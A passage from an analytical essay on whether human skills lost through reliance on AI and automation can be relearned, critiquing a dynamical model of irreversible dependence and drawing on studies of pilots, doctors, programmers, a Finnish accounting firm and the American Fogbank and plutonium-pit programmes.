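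The post sketches how a society might fail to respond. People could adopt beliefs that justify their reliance on AI and stop caring what happens 20 years ahead. They might choose AI systems that play down what they are losing, and dismiss careful studies that show it. Those who still worried would become a shrinking minority. The author found this story more convincing than expected, but considers other dangers from AI more plausible.

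### Where the two positions part

Optimists and pessimists can agree that skills fade without practice and that rebuilding them would take effort. Their remaining disagreement is about five questions.

- **Does skill return faster than people first learned it?** MacKenzie and Spinardi see no reason in principle why re-creating tacit knowledge should be easier than creating it. The quick hydrogen bomb programmes suggest that it sometimes is. Savings in relearning would help only people who once had the skill.
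- **Can records replace living teachers?** The Nth Country physicists managed without teachers on paper, while the Soviet engineers had to repeat most of the practical work. Weapons makers have since faced the same question with Fogbank, a warhead material that the United States had to learn to make again.
- **Can people grasp what they never knew?** In all the nuclear cases, people were trying to repeat something that other people had understood. If AI designed a system from the start, there may be no human explanation of it to recover.
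- **Can distrusted AI teach?** An AI system that had done the work for decades could be the most complete record of all. But beginners are badly placed to tell whether its lessons are correct.
- **Would a society hold its course?** Stalin gave the Soviet bomb top priority, whereas Britain's project struggled to get skilled staff from other parts of the government. Training a new generation of surgeons or engineers would take longer than either project, so several governments in a row would have to keep paying for it.

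## A mathematical model in which lost skill does not return

The pessimists' case is strongest if people need some remaining skill to relearn the rest. A society that let a skill fade far enough would then have nothing to build on, even if it were free to try relearning it. In *The enrichment paradox*, Park, Kim and Han (2026) express this idea in two equations and conclude that dependence on AI can become practically irreversible.

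Park and colleagues assume that people need existing capability in order to learn, that they learn by practising, and that they forget what they don't use. They took inspiration from *Buchnera aphidicola*, a bacterium that lives inside aphids. Its host provides much of what it needs, and over at least 200 million years its genome has shrunk from about 4,300 genes to 580. Park and colleagues think societies lose skills in much the same way. But unlike bacteria, people can consult libraries and know that their ancestors managed without AI, and optimists rely on these advantages.

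### The two equations

The model follows two quantities over time. H is human capability, from 0 (none) to 1 (full competence). D is delegation, the share of tasks that people hand to AI, also from 0 to 1. Capability changes at this rate:

dH/dt = α(H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD

Everything before the minus sign is learning, and α sets its overall speed. The factor 1 − D means that people learn only from tasks they still do themselves, and 1 − H slows their learning as they approach mastery. The disputed assumption is in H + ε, which makes people learn faster when they have more skill. If they have none, their learning rate depends on ε, a small number (usually 0.01 in the paper) representing what education or training can achieve from almost nothing. The last term is forgetting, and β sets its speed. People forget faster when they have more skill to lose and when they delegate more.

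The paper's baseline values are 0.05 for α and 0.03 for β. At these values, people at half of full capability who delegate half their tasks gain 0.0064 per unit of time through practice and lose 0.0075 through forgetting, so their skill slowly declines.

Delegation has an equation of its own:

dD/dt = γ(K − H)(1 − D)D + δD(1 − D)D̄

K is the capability of AI on the same scale as H. People delegate more when AI is better than they are, and γ sets how strongly they respond to the gap. They also delegate more when others do. D̄ is the average delegation in the population, and δ is the strength of this social pressure. The factor D(1 − D) makes AI spread slowly when it has few users and again when almost everyone has adopted it.

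The model has two stable states, and a society close to either one drifts towards it. One is autonomy, where people have full capability and delegate nothing (H = 1, D = 0). The other is dependence, where they have no capability and delegate everything (H = 0, D = 1). Where a society ends up depends on its starting skill and delegation. Once K reaches 1, only dependence is stable.

### The threshold near 0.85

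Park and colleagues also simulated 100 people following these rules, with some randomness, for 200 steps. When K was below 0.80, average capability stayed above 0.80. It fell to 0.594 at K = 0.85, to 0.162 at K = 0.90 and to 0.045 at K = 0.95. They call this decline the enrichment paradox, after a result in ecology in which a richer food supply destabilises populations of predators and prey.

The equations have no threshold at 0.85, because autonomy becomes unstable only at K = 1. The paper's explanation is that random fluctuations push some people into dependence early. But the figure of 0.85 must also partly reflect how skilled people are when AI arrives. The simulated people begin with an average capability of 0.8, so an AI at 0.85 is better than most of them from the first step. In another of the paper's calculations, people start at 0.95 and delegate very little, and their capability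 stays near 1 for every K below 1.

Park and colleagues place real systems on this scale by dividing an AI model's scores on professional tests by those of human experts. GPT-4 averaged 0.86 in March 2023, and GPT-4.1 averaged 0.96 two years later. They cap the ratio at 1, but the equations work with larger values. K is probably 1 or more for a society that has relied on AI for decades.

### How long relearning takes

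According to the paper, recovery from near-zero skill takes about 1/(αε), or 2,000 time units at the baseline values. A society that delegated to AI for a decade would supposedly need "centuries of sustained AI-free practice".

This estimate overstates how long recovery would take because it uses only the initial speed of learning. When H is zero and nobody uses AI, capability grows by αε, or 0.0005 per unit of time. But learning speeds up as people improve, and the rate has almost doubled by the time H reaches 0.01.

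The equation has an exact solution. With D = 0, it becomes dH/dt = α(H + ε)(1 − H). Dividing by (H + ε)(1 − H) and integrating gives the time people need to get from zero to any level H:

t = ln[(H + ε) / (ε(1 − H))] / (α(1 + ε))

For H = 0.5 and ε = 0.01, the fraction inside the logarithm is 0.51/0.005, or 102. Its natural logarithm is about 4.6, so reaching half of full capability takes about 4.6/α, compared with the paper's estimate of 100/α. With ε = 0.25, the solution gives a time of only 1.4/α. The table gives the times in the model's units for α = 0.05.

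| ε | Estimate 1/(αε) | Exact time to reach H = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 80 | 29 |
| 0.1 | 200 | 45 |
| 0.01 | 2,000 | 92 |
| 0.0001 | 200,000 | 184 |

The exact recovery time grows only with the logarithm of 1/ε. If ε is a hundred times smaller, the estimate becomes a hundred times longer, but the exact time doubles. The paper's own sensitivity analysis agrees with the exact solution. Its recovery times range from 28 units at ε = 0.25 to 77.8 at ε = 0.01, and the exact solution reproduces them if people start from a capability of 0.01 instead of zero.

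The claim about a decade of delegation also fails. If the unit of time is a year, people who start with a capability of 0.8 and delegate everything for ten years fall to 0.59, and they need about 20 years without AI to return to 0.8. If the unit is a month, they fall to about 0.02 but need only eight years to return.

Loss would be truly permanent only if ε and the remaining skill were both exactly zero. But then nobody could have acquired the skill, since everyone starts without it.

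Park and colleagues defend their assumption by pointing out that people need algebra before they can learn calculus, and basic surgery before advanced surgery. These examples show that learners need other, simpler skills, but not that people who have lost calculus need some surviving calculus to relearn it. A society that had also lost algebra would have to relearn that first, so recovery would take longer. The model can't represent this because H is a single number, which can't capture how skills build on one another.

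*Cognitive Amplification vs Cognitive Delegation in Human-AI Systems* (2026) instead assumes that beginners learn fastest. The gain from each task is proportional to 1 − s, where s is the learner's current skill, so relearning needs no surviving skill. Under a rule of this kind, regaining half of full skill takes about 0.69/α. If α meant the same thing in both models and ε were 0.01, recovery would take between six and seven times as long in the model where learning needs surviving skill. The delay would matter a great deal to whoever paid for the recovery, but people would still recover.

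### Drifting back to AI

All these times assume that people stop using AI, but the second equation shows why they might not. Suppose K is 0.9, people have no skill left, and they still give 1% of their tasks to AI. With γ at 0.5, the paper's usual value, they will be delegating half their tasks after about ten units of time, even without social pressure, and their own capability will still be below 0.01.

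People go back to AI because it does the work better, and this incentive lasts until their skill exceeds K. If they stopped using AI entirely, they would need about 135 units of time to raise their skill from zero to 0.9. Only then could they resume using it without becoming dependent again. If K is 1 or more, they can never safely resume using it, because their skill, H, cannot rise above 1.

They would not need to give up AI completely if they could keep delegation at a fixed level. At the baseline values, people who always delegated 20% of their tasks would settle at a capability of about 0.85, and those who always delegated half at about 0.4. The lasting trap arises when the amount people delegate depends on how good the AI is.

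Huang and Vishnoi (2026), in *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation*, reach the same conclusion with different equations. When people delegate a fixed share of their tasks, their skill always settles at one level, which is full skill if they delegate nothing. A second, low-skill outcome appears only when they adjust their delegation according to whether they or the AI perform better. Beginners are the most vulnerable because even modest delegation can lead them to the low-skill outcome, and almost everyone in a society rebuilding a lost skill is a beginner. Better AI makes the low-skill outcome more likely. At the paper's default settings, someone as skilled as the AI ends up with no skill if they start by delegating more than a third of their tasks.

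The loss is therefore permanent in these models unless people can keep delegation low for long enough. A country might manage this with a law, but the law would have to stay in force while the country's workers were still much worse than the AI, and anyone who broke it would get better results than those who obeyed.

### Mandatory practice

Park and colleagues simulated a rule that people must do a fixed share of tasks without AI. With K at 0.9, average capability at the end of the simulation rose with the share:

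| Share of tasks done without AI | Final capability |
|---|---|
| No rule | 0.159 |
| 10% | 0.218 |
| 20% | 0.305 |
| 30% | 0.418 |
| 40% | 0.528 |

The paper emphasises that a 20% rule, equivalent to one AI-free day in a working week, preserves 92% more capability than no rule. That is correct, but the simulated people started with a capability of about 0.8 and still lost more than 60% of it under the rule. These results contradict the claim in the paper's introduction that such a rule would preserve most human capability.

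AI breakdowns have a similar effect in the simulation because they force people to practise. When AI was unavailable in a quarter of the steps, capability ended at 0.346, compared with 0.127 when it was always available. Both sets of simulations begin with skilled people, so they test whether practice prevents a loss of skill, not whether the same amount of practice would restore a skill already lost.

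Chowdhury, Ding and Nwankwo (2025), in *A Simple Model for AI-Induced De-skilling*, ask how much people should rely on AI, whereas the equations for delegation are based on an assumption about how much they will. In their model, a person sometimes has access to AI and sometimes has to do the task alone. The best policy is either to use AI whenever it is available or never to use it, depending on how often the task comes up, how fast the person's skill deteriorates and how often they have access to AI. A society that followed this advice would deliberately keep practising some skills and let others go.

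### How well the data support the model

Park and colleagues estimated β, the speed of forgetting, from studies of students using GPT-4, doctors performing colonoscopies with AI, drivers using GPS and airline pilots using autopilot. They took one figure for lost skill from each of the four studies and chose the β that reproduced it. As they acknowledge, this cannot test the model, because a curve with one adjustable rate can always be made to fit a single point. The calculation also leaves out learning, so these studies don't help estimate α.

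The researchers estimated α from mathematics scores in PISA, an international test of 15-year-olds. The average score across the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, fell from 500 in 2003 to 472 in 2022. Values of α from 0.0001 to 0.1 fitted the OECD averages about equally well, so the researchers used 102 scores from 15 countries, with the share of people online as a proxy for delegation. The best fit had α = 0.013 (95% confidence interval 0.008 to 0.038) and β = 0.004.

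The paper prefers its own model to a simple exponential decline because it has a better score on BIC, a measure that penalises extra parameters (521 against 547, where lower is better). That advantage depends on how the paper counts parameters. It counts three for its own model, which accounts for 94.6% of the variation in scores. The exponential decline accounts for 96.1% but needs 16 parameters, mostly to give each country its own starting level. An equation for how scores change also needs a starting level for each country, and the count of three omits these. Counting them in the same way would raise the model's BIC to about 590, which is worse than the exponential decline's.

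If time is in years, an α of 0.013 cannot be the speed at which people learn. On the paper's scale, the average score in 2003 corresponds to a capability of about 0.64. A child starting from zero would need almost 400 years to get there at this α, but real pupils do it in about ten years of school. So this α does not show that rebuilding lost skill would take centuries, although with it the model takes about 350 years to reach H = 0.5 from nothing with ε at 0.01, and 110 years even with ε at 0.25.

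At most, α describes how national average scores changed as successive groups of teenagers took the test and more people went online. No country's score came near zero, so the data contain no information about ε or about recovery from a complete loss of skill.

The scores may also have fallen for reasons unrelated to delegation. Park and colleagues mention the pandemic, curriculum changes and demographic shifts, and accept that they cannot establish a cause. But they note that scores were already falling before the pandemic and fell more steeply in countries with more internet use. Results from the next round, published in September 2026, stagnated or fell further in many countries. Education International's *New PISA report reveals decline in student performance amid chronic teacher shortage* (2026) attributes this partly to excessive use of AI, but also to shorter attention spans and teacher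 shortages.

Park and colleagues say that the evidence supports their rates of forgetting but not the two stable states or the threshold, which they call a "model-derived hypothesis". *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues, 2026), which models the effect of AI on human reasoning, also treats irreversible decline as an open empirical question.

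One way to test the hypothesis is to take AI away and see whether people improve. Park and colleagues cite some preliminary support from the GPT-4 study, in which students whose AI tutor gave only hints did as well without it as students who had never used AI. But according to the paper, those students' skills never declined, so they had no lost skill to recover. A proper test needs people who have lost a skill by relying on a machine and then gone back to practising without it.

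## How quickly people regain skills that a machine took over

In Park and colleagues' equations, how fast people learn depends only on their present skill and on how much they delegate. A surgeon who had lost nearly all skill would therefore improve no faster than a beginner at the same level. If people relearn faster than they first learned, a society could recover sooner than the model implies, as long as some people who once had the skill are still working.

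### Savings in relearning

The psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus published the first measurements of savings in relearning in 1885, with himself as the only subject. He memorised lists of meaningless syllables until he could recite them, waited for anything from minutes to a month, and then timed how long he needed to learn them again. The savings are the share of the original time that he no longer needed:

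savings = (original time − relearning time) / original time

Suppose a trainee takes 20 hours to learn to prepare a company's tax return, doesn't prepare one for five years, and then takes 12 hours to get back to the same standard. The savings are 8 of the original 20 hours, or 40%. If the trainee needed the full 20 hours again, the savings would be zero. Ebbinghaus still saved about a fifth of his time when he relearned lists of syllables after a month.

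Retraining can take much less time than the original training, even for someone who fails a test at the start. For example, a trainee might be unable to fill in a single form on the first day back, like a beginner, but still finish retraining in 60% of the time the original training took. A test given straight after a long break therefore understates how much of their training people have kept.

Most research on skill decay measures performance after a break. Earlier reviews, including one by Winfred Arthur and colleagues in 1998, found that people lose more skill the longer they go without using it, but these reviews covered fairly few studies, mostly with short breaks. *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025) combines 1,344 results from 457 reports on skills that involve some physical movement. Without practice, people lost half of their gains from training after about 6.5 months when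 researchers measured accuracy, 13 months for speed, and 11 months for a mixture. Someone returning to a job may therefore work at close to the old pace but make many more mistakes. The rate of loss may also depend on the type of task, its complexity and whether people get occasional practice.

These figures can't simply be extended to decades of disuse, because nobody knows whether the decline continues at the same rate. If it did, people would lose all their accuracy gains in little more than a year. *Resolving problems with the skill retention literature* (2024) concludes that there is still no definitive answer to how much skill people retain after a period of disuse. The figures also don't measure how quickly skill comes back. Researchers who study decay mostly treat relearning as a nuisance, because someone tested ten times in a row improves along the way, and their average score then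 overstates how much skill they had kept. Partly for this reason, the meta-analysis recommends separating retention from relearning. For a society trying to recover, the improvement from the first attempt to the tenth would be the more useful number.

### Airline pilots

Pilots were among the first professionals to hand much of their work to machines. Casner and colleagues describe a 1971 experiment in which Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained people to fly on instruments, then tested them after four months without flying. The trainees had retained their hand-eye skills well, such as scanning the dials and moving the controls, but had become much worse at remembering procedures, keeping track of the aircraft's position and recognising that something was wrong.

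Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested how well 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots flew by hand in a simulator. The pilots had flown almost 18,000 hours on average, mostly in highly automated aircraft. Only two ever practised without either the autopilot or the flight director, which shows a pilot what control movements to make. Even so, they flew reasonably well by hand. In 48 attempts at the arrival part of the flight without either system, they strayed off course in one and missed the assigned speed in seven. They missed the speed in four when the autopilot was flying, but the difference was not statistically significant.

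The pilots had more trouble when they had to navigate by radio beacons instead of the flight management computer. All of them had learned beacon navigation in training, but none still practised it.

| Navigation task | Pilots who made a significant error (of 16) |
|---|---|
| Tuning in a beacon | 1 |
| Flying to the beacon | 1 |
| Following the final approach course | 4 |
| Identifying the point at which to abandon the landing | 7 |
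| Staying above the minimum altitude | 3 |
| Flying the correct heading after abandoning the landing | 6 |

Nearly all the pilots still knew how to operate the equipment. Their serious errors came from failing to check the chart, work out where they were and decide what to do next. Only one pilot got through the whole exercise without a significant error.

The researchers also secretly disabled the system that warns of instrument failures. When they made every airspeed indicator give false readings, all 16 pilots noticed that something was wrong. But 15 came close enough to a stall to set off the stall warning, and half set it off at least four times.

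Casner and colleagues had no comparison group of pilots who had always flown without automation, so some of the pilots' errors may have nothing to do with lost skill. Pilots whose thoughts wandered more during the flight made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56). This could mean that pilots keep their skills by following what the computer is doing, or that inattentive pilots were worse navigators all along. Nobody retrained the pilots, so the experiment doesn't show how long they would have needed to improve.

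The results still suggest which skills need the most retraining. At a waterworks that had relied on AI, former operators might soon be able to work the valves and pumps again but take much longer to relearn how to diagnose an unfamiliar fault. The pilots had good initial training, however, and operators who had never learned to work the valves would not have even the manual skills to regain.

### Doctors

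A study of endoscopists in Poland is the best-known evidence that AI can erode professional skill. Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* reports that the doctors, who had each performed at least 2,000 colonoscopies, received a system that flags possible precancerous growths called adenomas. They could use it on some days but not others. In the three months before they received the system, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of colonoscopies. In the three months after, the rate in colonoscopies they did without AI was 22.4%, about a fifth lower.

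The study was observational and did not randomly assign doctors to use AI. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) points out that a before-and-after comparison cannot separate the effect of AI from other changes over the same period. For example, the patients might have been healthier or the doctors busier. Yuichi Mori, one of the study's researchers, wants more studies to confirm the effect.

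Even if AI did cause the fall, the doctors may not have forgotten much. They had years of experience and were still doing some colonoscopies unaided, so three months seems a short time in which to lose a fifth of their ability. The researchers suggest that constant exposure to AI makes doctors less motivated, less focused and less responsible when they work without it. If the doctors' attention had slipped, they might recover within weeks of losing the system for good, but if they could no longer recognise adenomas, they would need retraining. To find out which had happened, researchers would have to withdraw the system permanently and keep tracking how often the doctors find adenomas.

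Doctors may also notice a decline that doesn't show up in their hospital's statistics. In *From Future of Work to Future of Workers*, Ehsan, McNutt and colleagues (2026) followed 42 cancer specialists and other hospital staff for a year after their hospital introduced AI for planning radiation treatment. Planning became 15% faster and the plans improved, but some clinicians reported that their intuition was "rusting" and that they approved plans too quickly. This evidence comes from interviews, workshops and sessions in which staff thought aloud, so it shows how clinicians experienced the change. The study didn't measure how well they could plan a treatment without AI.

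### Programmers who never learned the skill

People who use AI from the start may have less to regain because they learned less in the first place. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) ran a randomised trial with 52 programmers who had never used Trio, a Python library for running several tasks at once. Everyone had up to 35 minutes to complete two programming tasks, and half could ask an AI assistant for help, including the complete solution. On a quiz taken afterwards without AI, the group with the assistant averaged 50%, compared with 67% for the others. They were also not significantly faster at the tasks.

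The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code. Programmers without AI had run into more errors during the tasks and had to fix them on their own, which probably taught them how to do it. The group without AI did better at every level of experience.

Quiz scores seemed to depend heavily on how people used the assistant. The four programmers who only had it write the code finished fastest, in 19.5 minutes on average, but scored 39%. Two others also had it write the code, then questioned it until they understood the result. They took 24 minutes and scored 86%. Seven who asked only about concepts and fixed their own errors scored 65%. These groups are tiny, and the participants chose their own approach, so the better scorers may have done well because they were more curious or more able.

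The trial measured never-skilling, the failure to learn a skill in the first place, because no participant knew Trio beforehand. Participants took the quiz right after the tasks and were not tested again, so the trial doesn't show whether those who had used AI could catch up. Those who had delegated everything to AI would presumably save little time over a beginner if they had to learn Trio properly a year later.

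The evidence over longer periods is only observational. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) tracked 10,419 users of Codeforces, a competitive programming site, from 2018 to 2025. Practice patterns that suggested reliance on AI were associated with slower improvement among most users, but not among those who had qualified for elite contests. One explanation is that the contests, which prohibit AI, select for people who use it to support their practice rather than replace it.

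### What happens after the AI is withdrawn

Many experiments now test people without AI after they have used it, but usually within minutes. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised experiments with a total of 1,222 people. In the first, participants, some of them with an AI assistant, solved 12 fraction problems. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning and set three more problems. Participants who had lost the assistant solved 57% of these and skipped 20%, while the others solved 74% and skipped 11%.

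Part of this gap came from a flaw in the design. The researchers excluded people who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but weak participants with AI could pass by copying its answers. When the researchers screened everyone with a test beforehand, the gap shrank to six points (71% against 77%), and the difference in skipping was no longer significant. Participants who said they had mostly asked for answers did worst, at 65%. Those who asked for hints scored 76%, about the same as people who had never had the assistant.

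The people with AI could not have forgotten how to subtract fractions in fifteen minutes, but they had missed some practice and had perhaps got used to having help. This is different from the slow decay of an established skill, and solving a few more problems without AI might have fixed it. But a habit of giving up early would seriously handicap anyone trying to rebuild a difficult skill. The Glasgow physicists in Collins's study of sapphire, for example, needed days of tiny adjustments to get a good reading.

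In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people who had asked for AI help with logic puzzles later solved 3.42 items a minute without it, compared with 3.86 for those who had not asked. However, weaker solvers may have been more likely to ask. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) found no harm in a randomised experiment once people lost access to AI, and less educated participants kept a modest part of their gains when they answered questions about the task.

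Few studies follow people for longer. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) describes two. Contractor and Reyes gave some of their 211 participants an AI assistant, which raised their later unaided scores by 0.27 standard deviations, and most of the gain remained after a week. Barcaui gave 120 people a surprise test 45 days after they had studied a subject, and those who had used a chatbot freely scored 11 percentage points lower than those who had studied in the traditional way. In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026), students who had used AI remembered less about their own programs than other students, both immediately and at a later test, with no sign that the gap had changed.

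All three studies measure how well people remember something they learned with or without AI. None measures how long people need to regain an established skill they have lost. Trials of AI tutors likewise mostly concern people learning something for the first time. Hümmer, Durner and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck*, surveyed AI users at a German university three times over six months, but they acknowledge that this was too short to show whether any loss of skill reverses. Fan knows of no system that measures how sustained AI use affects people's unaided ability across a population.

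### An accounting firm that gave up its software

The most informative case of recovery involves ordinary software instead of AI. An accounting firm in Finland with almost 1,000 employees had automated its management of fixed assets, such as buildings, vehicles and machines. In 2015 it withdrew the software, and its accountants had to do the work themselves again. *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2018) reports that the automation had lasted over a decade, but their fuller account, *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023), gives seven years, starting in 2008.

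The work is harder than it sounds because Finnish companies can record the falling value of an asset differently in their accounts and their tax returns. A company might write off €20,000 of a machine's cost in its accounts this year but only €15,000 for tax, leaving a €5,000 difference that somebody has to track and deal with later. If the same difference arises every year for six years and nobody tracks it, the two sets of figures end up €30,000 apart, and it is hard to work out why. The law gives little practical guidance, so accountants learn mostly from experience.

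The software did nearly all of this work. It calculated the write-offs and completed a copy of the tax form. It also supplied answers to questions the tax office was likely to ask, and one accountant copied and pasted those answers. The software could explain its calculations, but the accountants rarely looked at the explanations. The firm put one employee in charge of keeping everyone's knowledge up to date and only encouraged the others to attend outside training. An accountant the researchers call Amy recalled that she often stopped listening during internal training sessions because the software already took care of whatever they covered.

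Nobody noticed a problem while the software ran. It was reliable, the tax office was satisfied, and the accountants had more time for other work. Managers then decided to move everything to a single general accounting system, without realising how much the old software did. The accountants were asked what the new system should include, but they couldn't list functions they didn't know about. One of these was the step that allocated the differences between the accounts and the tax returns, which managers left out because they considered it a luxury.

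The employee responsible for everyone's knowledge disliked the decision and soon left. Some months after the change, clients and the tax office began asking why the figures didn't match. Nobody had been allocating the differences because, as Amy put it, "we kind of didn't even know" that the software had been doing it. One client asked how it could trust the firm's figures again.

The firm first hired consultants from the company that had made the old software. They traced the missing amounts with a spreadsheet and produced correct tax reports, which saved the firm from penalties. The accountants then began learning to do the work themselves. They studied the tax rules and the old software's manual, and asked colleagues in other departments how to interpret the law. They could still open old client records in the software, so they compared its results with their own and used its spreadsheets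 to work out how it had produced them. This worked for relatively simple cases. Managers organised workshops on example cases and made outside training compulsory. The accountants also wrote manuals so that the next person would not have to work everything out again.

By mid-2017, about two years after the switch, the accountants' skills were clearly improving. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues judged this from interviews instead of tests, and they don't claim that the accountants had fully regained their old ability. The recovery was also unpleasant and took a lot of staff time. One accountant who had previously done this work on the side now spent most of her time on it. The firm later tried to automate some of the repetitive steps again, while insisting that its staff understand them.

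The evidence comes from very few people. The 2018 paper draws on interviews with 16 people, only three of whom had used both the old and the new system. The 2023 paper adds interviews, mostly with the same people. Their memories of what they once knew may also be unreliable, particularly because they had disliked losing the software.

The firm had a lot of help that a society might lack after decades of reliance on AI. It could hire experts at the software company, send staff on courses and ask a department head who still knew the work well. It would have had no consultants to hire if every accounting firm had forgotten how to manage fixed assets. The software also followed rules that people had written, so anyone who knew the law could understand its results.

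### Forgetting and never having known

Two of the accountants lacked skills for different reasons. Sue, who had been at the firm for 15 years, had managed fixed assets by hand before the software arrived but had forgotten how. Amy joined around the time the firm introduced the software. She could handle standard cases but had never learned to do the difficult ones because the software always did them for her.

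If savings in relearning apply to this kind of work, Sue should have recovered faster than Amy. Her old training might also have helped her recognise a good explanation, whereas Amy had to learn what the problem was before she could look for an answer. But Rinta-Kahila and colleagues did not time either of them, and the two studied and solved problems together, so we can't tell how much time Sue's training saved her. The allocations stopped and went undone while Sue was still at the firm, which shows that former experience doesn't guarantee that someone will notice what is missing.

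The difference between relearning a skill and learning it for the first time matters more as reliance on AI continues. Suppose that a profession takes five years to learn, that former practitioners can relearn it in half the time, and that people work for 40 years after qualifying. If AI takes over all the work and nobody new trains, half of the original practitioners will still be of working age after 20 years. Restoring the profession to its old size would then take an average of 3.75 years of training per person, because half would need two and a half years and half would need five. This estimate is optimistic, since it assumes that former practitioners can relearn the job in half the time however long they have been away. After 40 years, all of them would be past working age, so everyone who trained would be a beginner and need the full five years.

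## Restarting weapons production after the makers have gone

Once the last practitioners have retired, anyone who wants their skill back has to work from documents, old equipment and surviving examples of their work. Weapons factories show how far these can replace the makers, because a government may stop ordering a weapon for decades, let the workforce scatter, and then be willing to pay heavily for the same weapon again.

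### Fogbank

Fogbank is the code name of a secret material in several American nuclear warheads. The Y-12 plant in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, made it until about 1989. A few years later the government decided it needed no more and dismantled the Fogbank factory, leaving only a small pilot plant that had made test quantities.

In 2000 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which looks after the warheads, began a programme to refurbish a submarine-launched warhead called the W76, and needed Fogbank again. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, investigated what went wrong and reported in *Nuclear Weapons* (2009) that the NNSA had kept few records of how it made Fogbank in the 1980s, and that almost all the staff who knew how had retired or left.

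The NNSA recognised the danger from the start. It planned to open a new factory in March 2005, leaving two years to relearn the process before full production, but the factory opened about a year late. It planned to practise in the pilot plant until then, but moved the money to other warheads in 2003 and restored only some of it, in 2004. The agency also considered a substitute that would be cheaper and easier to make, but dropped the idea, partly because the Navy preferred a material with a record of successful nuclear tests, and partly because the agency had made Fogbank before and was confident it could do so again. It had warned against assuming that "we did it before so we can do it again" in its own review of an earlier warhead programme.

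In March 2007 the engineers found problems with their final batches of Fogbank. The NNSA declared a "Code Blue", which made Fogbank a priority for all its laboratories and factories, but the agency still missed its September 2007 deadline for the first refurbished warhead. The factory was producing usable Fogbank by spring 2008, and the first warhead followed that September, a year late.

GAO puts the extra cost at $69 million. NNSA spent $22 million on solving the production problems, $23 million on developing the substitute after all, and $24 million on keeping the warhead assembly plant and its technicians ready during the delay. Some accounts give $92 million because they count the $23 million twice. Neither figure includes what NNSA had always planned to spend on the new factory.

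### The impurity

*Fogbank: Lost Knowledge Regained*, a 2009 article in a Los Alamos laboratory journal, explains why the first attempts failed. The engineers had tried to reproduce the old factory, but some of the design records were vague, and some of the new equipment was equivalent to the original but not identical. Differences that had seemed trivial mattered once production began.

As the deadline approached, the engineers changed several parts of the process at once. The Fogbank improved, but they did not know which change had worked. They found the cause only afterwards, when they could study the process without stopping production. One raw material had always contained an impurity. The old purification method left some of it behind, and a later step needed it to give the Fogbank the right structure. The new factory's Fogbank was worse because the factory purified the raw material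 more thoroughly.

The original makers did not know that they needed the impurity. They had set a maximum for it, as one would for any contaminant, but no minimum. A new engineer could therefore follow the specification and still fail. Y-12 now adds the substance deliberately and monitors the amount.

The experienced people could not have named the missing ingredient either, so this case does not prove that records cannot replace them. They might have recognised a bad batch sooner or remembered similar failures, since the original team had run into some. But the process had worked because of a feature of the old factory that nobody had noticed, much like the short lead in the lasers that Collins studied. An exact copy of the old purification equipment would have preserved that feature better than a manual or a retired chemist.

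The engineers were able to make the product again before they understood it. They eventually understood it better than the original makers had, because after the failure they had to investigate something the original makers had got right by luck.

### Disagreement over the cause

The NNSA denies that it ever forgot how to make Fogbank. In a reply reproduced in the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009), the agency says such trouble is to be expected when starting a new production line for a complex material. It concedes that the job was harder because experienced staff had left, but maintains that the new Fogbank is at least as good as the old.

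This reply is partly convincing, because the agency might have met the same problem in any new factory with better purification, even with all its old staff. But the denial is hard to reconcile with the agency's own assessment in 2000. According to GAO, the NNSA had recognised that it lacked the knowledge, expertise and facilities to make Fogbank, and it planned precautions for that reason.

GAO itself mostly blames management. The schedule for the new factory left no time for delays, the agency and its contractor argued over which safety rules applied, and the manager of the warhead programme had no authority over the construction. GAO points out that the factory opened a year late and that the warhead was delayed by almost exactly the same amount.

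The agency had allowed two years to relearn the process. The factory opened in 2006 and made its first usable Fogbank about two years later, in 2008, which supports GAO's account. It roughly met the schedule despite the mysterious impurity, but only through an emergency effort at the end.

Nuclear Watch New Mexico's *Curating the Stockpile* goes further than GAO and concludes that the agency only needed to give Fogbank some emphasis. The group favours disarmament and objects that supporters of a new generation of warheads had used the loss of Fogbank to argue for building them. Those supporters therefore had a reason to exaggerate how much the agency had forgotten, and their opponents had a reason to play it down.

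Poor management and lost knowledge also overlap more than the argument suggests. The Fogbank factory was the first new manufacturing facility at Y-12 in 30 years, and GAO thought that the lack of recent experience in managing construction and applying safety rules made problems more likely. Y-12 had lost some of its knowledge of how to build a factory, as well as the knowledge of how to run this one. GAO later found that the NNSA had never acted on its recommendation about realistic schedules, and that similar trouble with new facilities affected materials including uranium and lithium.

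Y-12 has since restarted production of another warhead material, according to the Department of Energy's *U.S. Restores Key Nuclear Weapons Manufacturing Capability After 20 Years* (2026). The material is an alloy that the country had been taking from a limited old supply for two decades. Experts from the Los Alamos and Livermore laboratories examined the manufacturing process and the finished alloy before the NNSA approved it. As with Fogbank, the factory's staff could get help from some of the world's best-equipped materials scientists.

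### Plutonium pits

The United States is also trying to resume large-scale production of pits, the plutonium cores of nuclear weapons. From 1952 to 1989 the Rocky Flats plant near Denver made almost all of the country's pits. Production stopped after federal agents raided the plant over environmental violations.

The people restarting production have had both records and teachers. When Rocky Flats closed, its staff packed their data, laboratory notebooks and welding procedures into hundreds of boxes, which ended up in a Denver vault. *Raiders of the Lost Archive* (Coggeshall, 2020) describes them as "nearly forgotten". In August 2020 a small team sent archive material from the vault to Los Alamos as part of a project to organise and digitise it (Department of Energy, 2020).

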